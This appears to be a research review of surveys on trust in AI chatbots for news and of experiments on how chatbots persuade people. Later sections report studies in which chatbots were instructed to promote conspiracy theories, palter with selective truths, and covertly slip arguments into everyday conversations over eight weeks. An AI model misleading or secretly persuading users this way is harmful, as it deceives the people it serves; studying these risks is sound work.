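Many people who use chatbots for news also want them to judge it. Across 45 countries and territories, 42% of these users ask follow-up questions and 33% ask how reliable a news source is. Asking about reliability ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where people trust the news less. In such places, a chatbot could give people news that does not depend on a press controlled by those in power. It could also become the only authority people use to decide which sources to believe. The survey does not show how good the chatbots' advice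 was.

### Summaries that nobody asked for

Far more people encounter AI through a search engine than through a chatbot they choose to open. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of American adults in Pew's August survey said they come across these summaries at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. Simon and colleagues found that 57% of people in the nine countries they surveyed had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week.

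Eddy notes that the rise may mean summaries have become more common, people notice them more, or both. Another 9% of Americans were not sure how often they see AI summaries. Surveys can undercount exposure because some people read a summary without realising that AI wrote it.

In *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, Reed (2026) found that seven in ten American adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to find out whether it is true. Someone who looks up a claim they doubt may therefore see an AI system's answer above the reporting they were looking for. The Reuters Institute says that Google disables its AI summaries for some news searches, particularly about breaking events, but shows them for background questions on the same subjects.

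### Why trust looks low and high at once

The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report finds that 20% of people worldwide trust the news they get, or would get, from AI chatbots, while 37% say they trust most news most of the time. In the United Kingdom, only 6% trust news from chatbots. Yet other surveys find that most people who use AI for facts trust what it tells them.

Much of the gap comes from who was asked. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, against 17% of non-users. If about 10% of the public are users, overall trust should be 0.10 × 44% + 0.90 × 17%, or 19.7%, which matches the reported 20%. The figure for the whole public therefore mostly measures what people think of a product they don't use for news, and is a poor guide to how a user will treat the next answer.

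| What people were asked about | Who answered | Share expressing trust |
|---|---|---|
| News from AI chatbots (Reuters Institute) | General public, many countries | 20% |
| News from AI chatbots (Reuters Institute) | Chatbot users | 44% |
| AI's answers to factual questions (Simon) | People who use AI for such questions, nine countries | 75% |
| AI's news answers (Simon) | People who use AI for news, nine countries | 72% |
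| Information in AI search summaries (Eddy) | US adults who have seen them | 58% "at least some", including 7% "a lot" |

The figures for users also differ widely, from 44% in one Reuters Institute survey to 72% in the other. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. Someone can trust the answers they have received and still doubt news from chatbots in general. The results also depend heavily on the cut-off for trust. Pew's 58% counts everyone with at least some trust in AI summaries, up from 53% in 2025, but only 7% trust them a lot, and 41% trust them not too much or not at all.

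It is also unclear why users trust chatbots more than non-users do. They may have learned from experience that the answers are good. Or people who already trusted chatbots may have been the first to try them, while those who got bad answers gave up and now count as non-users. The Reuters Institute leans towards trust as a reason for use, because more people use chatbots for news in countries where more people trust them for it. But the same pattern would appear if use produced trust. Following the same people over several years could separate the explanations. Trust in the whole public should rise as more people become users if experience builds trust, but stay about the same if trusting people are merely joining first.

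People also choose which chatbot they use, perhaps sometimes for political reasons, so researchers cannot use a survey of one chatbot's users to predict how everyone else would respond to it.

People who know more about AI seem a little warier of it. Simon and colleagues gave respondents true-or-false questions about how AI works. Higher scorers had heard more about AI tools, but among people with similar awareness, they used and trusted the tools slightly less. The difference came mainly from knowing AI's limitations. This is weak evidence of calibrated trust, since the researchers did not test whether higher scorers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

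People see search summaries without choosing to, so the summaries fit neither pattern neatly. The Reuters Institute found that trust predicts use of chatbots much better than use of social media, and suggests that this is because people go to social media for other reasons and run into news there. Search summaries probably work similarly, since someone who distrusts chatbots can avoid them but will still see a summary when looking up a train strike or a senator's age. Exposure can therefore grow fast even when public trust is low.

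### Trusting a chatbot more than a politician

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that consults people in many countries about AI, has reported that more people trust their chatbot than their elected representative. This may reflect distrust of politicians as much as trust in AI.

The project surveys people online, which leaves out those without internet access and probably overrepresents people who already use chatbots. Its sample is spread over many countries and includes few people from any one of them, so it is a poor guide to opinion in a particular democracy. Respondents also probably mean different things by "trust" when they rate representatives and chatbots. They may say they distrust their representative because they think the representative will not act in their interests, and say they trust their chatbot only because they think its answers are usually right. Someone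 could hold both views and still want the representative, not the chatbot, to vote on the budget.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

What people tell a pollster is an imperfect guide to their epistemic trust, and the error can run in either direction.

People may rely on answers they do not especially trust. When Simon and colleagues asked why people use AI, 64% said it gave them answers faster and more easily, 56% liked being able to ask in ordinary language, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. For a small question, such as when a bridge opened, many users would be right to accept a probable answer rather than spend time checking it. But a mistake can then spread widely even if nobody trusts the source much.

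Some people may say they trust AI and still check it. The best available survey evidence on this comes from the Reuters Institute, which asked how often people click through to original news sources. Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of all respondents said they always or often do so from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news at all, so about four in nine of those users say they regularly click through (between 37% and 53%, allowing for rounding). The gap between chatbots and search therefore largely reflects how many people use each.

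Among people who click, 51% of chatbot users want more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users are more likely than the others to click to verify the news or learn about its source, so at least some of them seem to think a chatbot's answer needs checking.

The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember how often they click, or give the answer that makes them look careful. Browsing records avoid this problem. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, analysed American adults' Google searches from March 2025. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. These are percentages of visits to one search engine, so they can't be compared directly with the share of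 chatbot users who say they often click, but they suggest that people rarely check a summary's sources. Part of the difference between 8% and 15% may arise because Google shows summaries for the kinds of question that a short answer can settle. A reader who doesn't click may also have ignored the summary instead of believing it.

In Pew's survey, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes see information there that they think is inaccurate. When asked how easy it is to tell what is true, 29% said it was easy, 36% said it was difficult and 34% were not sure. Haner's figures could reflect a sceptical public that catches errors, but Pew did not check the answers, so some of the supposed errors may have been true statements that users did not want to believe. Respondents also cannot report the errors they fail to notice, which are the ones most likely to change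 what a public believes.

The consequences for the jury theorem depend on how much trust it takes for people to defer. In Pew's survey, about 83% of American adults had come across AI search summaries at least rarely. Of those, 58% had at least some trust in the summaries and 7% had a lot, or about 48% and 6% of all adults. On a question that people would otherwise get right 55% of the time, a repeated error decides what most people believe if more than 9.1% of them adopt it. The error could easily pass that threshold if "some" trust is enough to make people adopt a summary's answer, but it would usually fall short if it takes "a lot". Only experiments can show which is closer to the truth.

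## Experiments on whether trust or argument does the persuading

In an experiment, researchers can change either what people think of a chatbot or the arguments it makes, while keeping the other the same.

There are two main explanations for why talking to a chatbot changes people's minds. One is that people think of AI as knowledgeable and impartial, so they defer to its verdict regardless of the reasons it gives. The other is that the chatbot gives them evidence they hadn't come across, which would have persuaded them just as much if it had come from a librarian. If people defer, whoever controls a trusted system can change their beliefs by changing its verdict. But if they respond to evidence, the controller also needs a convincing case, which critics can attack in public.

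### Removing one ingredient at a time

The best-known demonstration that AI can correct false beliefs comes from two experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. People who believed a conspiracy theory described it, gave their reasons, and then discussed it with an AI model that argued against it. The discussions reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people's ratings typically vary. The effects were large for a correction and persisted two months later. But the researchers had told participants that they would be talking to a neutral AI system, so some may simply have deferred to it.

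In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the treatment with 2,193 American adults, removing one possible cause of persuasion at a time. Each participant named a conspiracy theory and explained what made it convincing. A language model restated the theory as a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. The analysis covers participants whose first rating was 50 or above.

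| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Chatbot told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
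| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Withholding facts was the only change that made a large difference. Without evidence or reasoning, the chatbot used stories, analogies and sympathy. It might ask someone who doubted the official account of September 11 to think about the victims and the rescuers. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Among people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 5.7% ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5% after the standard conversation. The chatbot still said that the theory was false, so if people had simply been deferring to its verdict, they should have changed their minds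 about as much as in the other versions.

This result doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of facts. Taking away the chatbot's facts may also have reduced people's trust in it, since a chatbot that answers a detailed argument about melting steel with an analogy may seem evasive or ignorant. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction removed several things at once, including facts, citations and precision.

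Changing how the chatbot appeared to people made little difference to its influence on their beliefs. Announcing its aim in advance removed its apparent neutrality, yet belief still fell by 9.1 points. But each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect. If the chatbot's neutral image accounted for a quarter of its influence, the experiment would probably have missed it.

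Costello and colleagues also analysed what the chatbot wrote. Belief fell further when its first message relied more on facts and rebuttal, and also when it cited credible sources and expert consensus. Building rapport and telling stories made no detectable difference. The researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them. Most mentioned facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned the chatbot's expertise or trustworthiness. These explanations are weaker evidence than the experiment, since people may not notice that they are trusting a source. And citing an expert consensus relies on people trusting the experts, and trusting the chatbot to report them correctly.

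### What people think of the source

Before the conversation, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, discussing the theory with the chatbot lowered belief by 10.7 points more than discussing an unrelated topic did. The effect grew by about 2.1 points with each step up the trust scale. It would therefore be about six points larger for someone who agreed with the statement than for someone who somewhat disagreed, which is three steps lower on the scale.

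People who distrust AI in general still respond to it, but trust seems to increase the effect appreciably. However, the researchers did not assign people their level of trust, and those who trust AI may differ in other ways that make them easier to persuade.

Other researchers have instead controlled whom people thought they were talking to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that people changed their minds about as much when they thought they were talking to a human expert as when they thought they were talking to an AI. Goel, Bergeron and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Influence?*, studied 1,690 Americans who each held a false or unsupported belief. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, everyone talked to ChatGPT, but the researchers told some people it was a human expert and others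 it was a layperson. ChatGPT reduced people's certainty whatever the label, except on a few beliefs common among Republicans about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

Labelling a message as AI-written affects how people receive it. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which everyone read the same argument against their own view on a policy. People were more open to the argument, though not necessarily persuaded by it, when they thought an AI system had written it. This was because they saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

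Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found the opposite preference. They showed 4,927 Americans identical text as either an AI search summary or an ordinary search result. People trusted the text somewhat less when it appeared as an AI summary, although this difference did not hold in one of the statistical checks. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people also trusted comments more when the label named a human author rather than an AI system. The findings may conflict because people judge AI against different alternatives, and it looks more impartial beside a political opponent than beside a search engine or a person with no known stake in the question.

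Experiments with labels therefore suggest that people can learn from AI without any special reverence for it, but these experiments cannot show that trust is unnecessary. A source labeled as a layperson will soon seem well informed if it produces names, dates and measurements on demand, so the content of its messages can restore whatever trust the label took away.

### A warning that the chatbot is biased

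People have more reason to resist a source if they think it favours the other side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief about economics that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT then tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three rounds of conversation, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible without making up evidence.

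Before the conversation, some participants saw a blank screen. Others read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts, without being told which way. A third group read that ChatGPT had been trained on material that leaned towards the opposing party, described as progressive sources for Republicans and conservative ones for Democrats. The strongest warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's re-election effort, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both Republicans and Democrats also saw a real photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

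On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning cut persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. It also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warning that mentioned bias without specifying its direction had no detectable effect.

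DiGiuseppe and Robison checked the transcripts for signs that people had stopped listening to a source they considered biased. They measured how much each participant wrote, and had a language model compare the conversations in pairs to judge which participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but were no more dismissive than anyone else. The researchers think the warning put them on their guard as partisans and motivated them to look for counterarguments.

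If so, distrust made ChatGPT less persuasive by changing how people treated its evidence. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is neutral may accept a figure about tax revenue without question, while someone who suspects it of favouring the other party looks for what the figure leaves out, and so finds it less convincing. This may not explain the whole difference, because a chatbot replies to what people write, and those who argued more will have received different replies.

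The strongest warning lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations. The experiment therefore cannot show what would happen if people stopped trusting ChatGPT altogether, and the 28% loss does not measure how much of the chatbot's influence came from trust. This result does not contradict Costello and colleagues' findings, because their first experiment would probably have missed a loss of that size. Their participants also had no particular reason to connect the chatbot with a rival party.

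### Citations, detail and tone

Features that make an answer look reliable can increase trust in it even when they provide no evidence for it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, built a website where 303 people each asked ten questions of their own choosing and rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's answers. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations got links from a web search for the answer, while the rest got links picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

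Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations increased trust further. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants could see a link's address by hovering over it, but they did this for fewer than one in ten answers with citations. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. This last comparison was not randomised, and people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

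In Li and Aral's larger experiment, invented or broken references increased trust in AI search summaries as much as valid ones did. Only Ding and colleagues found that relevance mattered, perhaps because an invented reference can look relevant, while a random link about someone else's question may look wrong as soon as readers see its address.

Readers can reasonably trust an answer more because it has citations, even if they don't open them. Citations make mistakes easier to catch, which gives whoever produces the answer more reason to be careful. But this holds only if somebody checks the citations, and if systems that cite their sources are in fact more accurate.

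Ding and colleagues, like Li and Aral, measured how much people said they trusted an answer, but not whether it changed their beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured belief directly by asking 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI-written reply. The replies were brief or detailed, with more facts, statistics and citations in the detailed ones, and their tone was hedged, neutral or emphatic.

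Detailed replies moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than brief ones. Either trust or argument could explain this, because extra statistics are extra evidence and also make the writer look well informed. The effect of tone is harder to attribute to evidence, because the researchers kept the content the same. Compared with hedged replies, neutral ones moved people 5.8 points further and emphatic ones 3.4 points further. Neutral replies also made people more likely to switch sides, while emphatic ones did not, so too much certainty may make a reply less persuasive.

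The AI was always right on the factual claims, and the share of correct answers rose from 63% to 80% after participants read its replies. They were therefore right to move towards its position, but the experiment gave them no sign that it was reliable.

### Evidence that people take on trust

People who think the moon landings were fake often ask why the American flag stood out as if in a breeze. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot explained in one reply that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out. This is a good answer and counts as evidence, but few readers have examined the flag. Those who accept that the rod existed without looking it up are taking the chatbot's word for it, which is epistemic trust even if they told the researchers that they distrust AI.

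Some arguments require less trust. The chatbot also wrote that a fake landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for more than 50 years, and readers can judge for themselves how likely that is. But such arguments were a small part of what it wrote. In the first experiment, about 47% of its distinct claims were specific statements of fact and 4% were inferences. In the second, which used a newer model, the shares were 37% and 16%.

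For most of this material, then, evidence and trust can both explain why people were persuaded. Someone who learns about the rod relies on the chatbot for the fact, then judges for themselves whether it answers their doubt about the flag. Hardwig thought this kind of reliance could be rational.

The experiments are evidence against a cruder form of deference, in which most believers would give up a conspiracy theory just because an AI system said it was false. They do not show that people would reject false facts that sounded equally specific, and DiGiuseppe and Robison cite work in which chatbots instructed to promote conspiracy theories also persuaded people. Still, it is better for the public to respond to specific claims than to verdicts, because anyone can look up a claim, such as how the flag was made, and show other people if the chatbot got it wrong.

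*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI system made people believe misinformation less but gave them no lasting skill in telling true from false. This would be expected if they had accepted the system's facts without learning how to assess such claims. But it is only weak evidence that they deferred to the system, because knowing that a rod held out the flag on the Moon would not help anyone judge a different rumour, whether they took that fact on trust or were convinced by argument.

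### A design that could separate them

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) comes closest to separating trust from argument. In one of its experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and an AI assistant then advised them on five of these. The last of the five was the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and on that question the assistant always supported the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer.

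Students who follow a message that gives no reasons are deferring to it. The one-line message persuaded 17% of students to abandon a correct answer in which they had been 95% confident on average. Chance would account for about 3%. The 17% is also well above the 9.1% that would tip the majority in the jury theorem's worked example. Conversation persuaded 42%, so arguing for an answer was considerably more persuasive than just stating it. But the arguments were for wrong answers, so the students were responding to something that only resembled good evidence.

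The researchers also varied how much the assistant deserved to be trusted. On the four earlier questions it had been right every time for some students and wrong every time for others. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question, which showed them how reliable the assistant was. Among those students, the wrong advice on the last question persuaded the following shares:

| | Assistant had been wrong four times | Assistant had been right four times |
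|---|---|---|
| One-line message | 6% | 25% |
| Conversation | 21% | 67% |

A discredited assistant that gave an argument persuaded 21% of participants, which was not clearly above chance. A trusted assistant persuaded 25% without an argument and 67% with one. In percentage points, the gain from combining trust and argument was far larger than the sum of their separate gains, but the researchers found no significant interaction in their planned test, which compares odds.

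The assistant's past accuracy made no detectable difference to students who never learned the correct answers. In conversation, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of them, and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a gap that could be due to chance. People who ask a chatbot about a distant war or an old scandal are usually in the same position, because nobody tells them whether the answer was right.

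Another experiment compared AI advisers with human ones and gave everyone feedback. On the last question, the AI's success rate was 90% if it had a perfect record and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. People may expect software to be more consistent than a person. Jones and colleagues also suggest that the human advisers, who were ordinary participants, could not explain even the correct answers convincingly, so their good records earned them little credit.

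Two features of the experiment prevent a clear conclusion. The researchers introduced the one-line message as a hint from "an experimental AI assistant" but the conversation partner only as "an advisor", so the two groups may have started with different levels of trust. The experiment also had no condition in which students could confirm the assistant's facts before deciding what followed from them.

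A fuller experiment would give people feedback, as Jones and colleagues did, so that some learn that a chatbot is reliable and others learn that it is not. Each person would then receive only a verdict, the verdict with a factual argument, or the same argument after already confirming its facts, for example by opening the original records. People who change their minds after receiving only a verdict are deferring to the chatbot. If the chatbot's reliability affects persuasion when its facts are unconfirmed but not once people have confirmed them, then people were persuaded because trust led them to accept the facts. If people are persuaded by an unreliable chatbot after confirming its facts, the evidence must be what persuaded them.

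The design would work better on questions where both sides accept the same documents, because confirming a fact usually means trusting someone else's record of it. Someone convinced that the moon landing was faked may reject NASA's records along with the chatbot's description of them.

### Warnings weaken true corrections too

The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was correcting people, so the partisan warnings helped misconceptions survive, even though they used only accurate statements and authentic photographs. A politician who wanted to protect a false belief would not need to control the chatbot, since calling it biased might be enough to weaken its corrections. The strongest warning also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their own opinions. Similar warnings might protect people from a chatbot that really was slanted, but the experiment did not test that.

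More general warnings may not protect people either. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments in which 1,223 participants read a misleading article written by AI. Discrediting AI as a source beforehand lowered their trust in AI-written information in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's claims afterwards reduced that influence, and combining the warning with the correction eliminated it.

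A warning about the source does little to calibrate people's trust, because it doesn't help them tell where the system is right or wrong. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students came to rely less on the bad assistant than on the good one only when they found out, question by question, which answers had been wrong.

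## Experiments in which the AI was made to mislead or slant

True claims usually have more evidence behind them than false ones, so a chatbot that persuades people with evidence might be better at correcting false beliefs than at creating them. The debunking experiments could not test this, because their chatbots argued only for the truth. Researchers have since instructed chatbots to promote conspiracy theories, campaign for politicians, and slip an argument into everyday conversations without telling the user.

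### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on the same 0-to-100 scale that the debunking experiments used. The researchers then randomly assigned OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory in a text conversation. The first experiment used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. They had another AI system check the claims.

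| Version of GPT-4o | Belief when it argued for the theory | Belief when it argued against | Average accuracy of its claims, for and against (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | up 13.7 points | down 12.1 points | 70 and 79 |
| Standard | up 11.9 points | down 12.9 points | 77 and 89 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | up 4.8 points | down 11.2 points | 90 and 91 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o promoted the theories about as effectively as it debunked them. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The chatbot told them about supposed classified documents and laboratory findings, and they ended 99% confident. The standard model followed the instruction to mislead as readily as the version without safeguards.

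The experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so some of the change could be drift between ratings. But drift would have affected both groups in the same way, so it would not explain the gap of about 26 points between them after the first experiment.

Debunking did cause more large changes in belief than promotion. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 8% that far. After talking to the misleading chatbot, many people thought a theory might have some truth to it. Fewer people changed their minds after hearing the case against a theory, but more of those who did gave it up almost entirely.

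The misleading chatbot also made a better impression. People's general trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after they talked to it, compared with 0.37 points after they talked to the debunking chatbot. They rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information, though they rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have found the debunking chatbot more adversarial because they had chosen theories they half believed, so it had to challenge their judgement. The difference in trust is small, but if people's trust were calibrated, it would have risen more after the more accurate conversations.

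### Correction and a rule about accuracy

After measuring the effect, the researchers told everyone who had talked to the misleading chatbot that it had deceived them. In a second conversation, an AI then rebutted the chatbot's false claims one by one. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, ending both times below its level before the misleading conversation.

New beliefs of this kind are therefore fairly easy to correct, at least straight away. But the correction came within minutes, from people who knew exactly which false claims the chatbot had made and could say with authority that they were false. A person who picks up a false belief in a private conversation may never find out that it is false.

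The instruction to be accurate worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the chatbot failed to argue for the theory as instructed, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In many of these, it began by promoting the theory but turned against it as it set out the facts. The reported averages imply that belief rose by about 8 points in the remaining conversations, compared with 11.9 points without the instruction. So roughly half of the improvement came from conversations that turned into debunkings, and half from weaker arguments for the theory in the rest.

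That leaves a rise of 8 points from claims that were mostly true. Costello and colleagues describe this as paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot arguing that there was a plot to kill John F. Kennedy could truthfully report that a congressional committee concluded in 1979 that there probably was one, but leave out that a scientific panel later rejected the acoustic evidence behind that conclusion. A fact-checker who checked each claim in such a conversation would find few false ones.

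This result is encouraging for an operator that wants its chatbot to inform people, because one addition to the system prompt removed more than half of the effect on false belief and left debunking about as strong as before. The addition offers no protection against an operator that wants to mislead, because the operator writes the system prompt.

### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), studied what makes conversations with AI persuasive. They had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. They then measured people's agreement with that position on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with a control group's.

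The researchers gave the models different strategies. The models moved people by 8.3 points on average when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and so did a canvassing technique that draws out people's own experiences. Tailoring the argument to information about the person added less than half a point.

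Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions the researchers tested, and 75% among models that companies had already post-trained.

The chatbots became less accurate as they made more claims. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Accuracy dropped similarly for GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, attributes this to chatbots eventually running out of good facts when they have to keep producing them.

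The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. A company could therefore unintentionally make a chatbot less truthful by rewarding it for changing minds. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than a version from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gain in persuasion to post-training, which outsiders could not inspect.

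The researchers also estimated that a chatbot with every advantage they had tested would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed with it. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. Building a highly persuasive chatbot doesn't require a large company's resources. A small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose which of its draft replies to send.

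The later paper *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans using the same instruction about facts and evidence, and found that it did not make the models more persuasive overall. In the second experiment, the instruction raised the share of people Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded from 17% to 20%, but lowered GPT-5's share from 20% to 11%. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion, while urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had a strong one.

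Chen and colleagues did not randomise what the models said within each conversation, so a chatbot may have urged action mainly when someone already seemed convinced. They also covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Still, their results make it doubtful that adding claims always makes a chatbot more persuasive. The newer models were willing to argue, and only one conversation in the whole project included a refusal.

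In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI models competed with champion debaters and political canvassers across nearly 20,000 conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the models moved people's views about five points further than the human experts did.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that campaigned for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 American election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the results on a 100-point scale. When the chatbots discussed policy, the one for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments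 before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

Americans had probably heard so much about the two candidates that a chatbot could add little. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar result for policy issues, where 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

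Science News reports that the American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, even when they moved people several points on the scale. Lisa Argyle, a social scientist who was not part of the team, said the conversations changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but not what they thought of their own.

The chatbots did little to strengthen the views of people who already agreed with them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* similarly reports that, in an experiment with 1,968 people, conversations with GPT-4 made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days but could not make them more confident. So someone who controls a chatbot may find it easier to weaken people's views than to strengthen them.

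Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to stick to the facts. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots campaigning for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai suspect that the models have more information about one side's case than the other's. If so, a chatbot could mislead one group of voters more than another even if its operator treated both alike.

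Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that everyone in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Participants had also agreed to discuss politics with it. An operator trying to influence its users secretly could not count on them to pay attention or to bring up politics.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested secret persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. New users could bring a summary of their preferences from the AI system they already used, so that the service would suit them from the start.

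For the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to do weekly tasks such as planning a trip or fact-checking a political claim. Average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and ended higher than people's trust in AI generally. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups for eight weeks and paid them $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

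One group of 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could do so only when the conversation turned to a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences that followed naturally from what came before. Another 1,106 people used an unaltered assistant. The remaining 632 also used the unaltered assistant, then had one final conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

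The researchers chose basic income because it would be easy to influence people on it. Few Americans have firm views on the policy, politicians seldom discuss it, and it connects with many everyday subjects. But after five weeks, only a third of the group with the altered assistant had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention.

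Eight weeks of this moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: roughly zero to 0.069) in the direction the assistant argued, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or half a point.

The researchers also treated one survey question, on payments of $1,500 a month, as a vote. The hidden arguments moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9).

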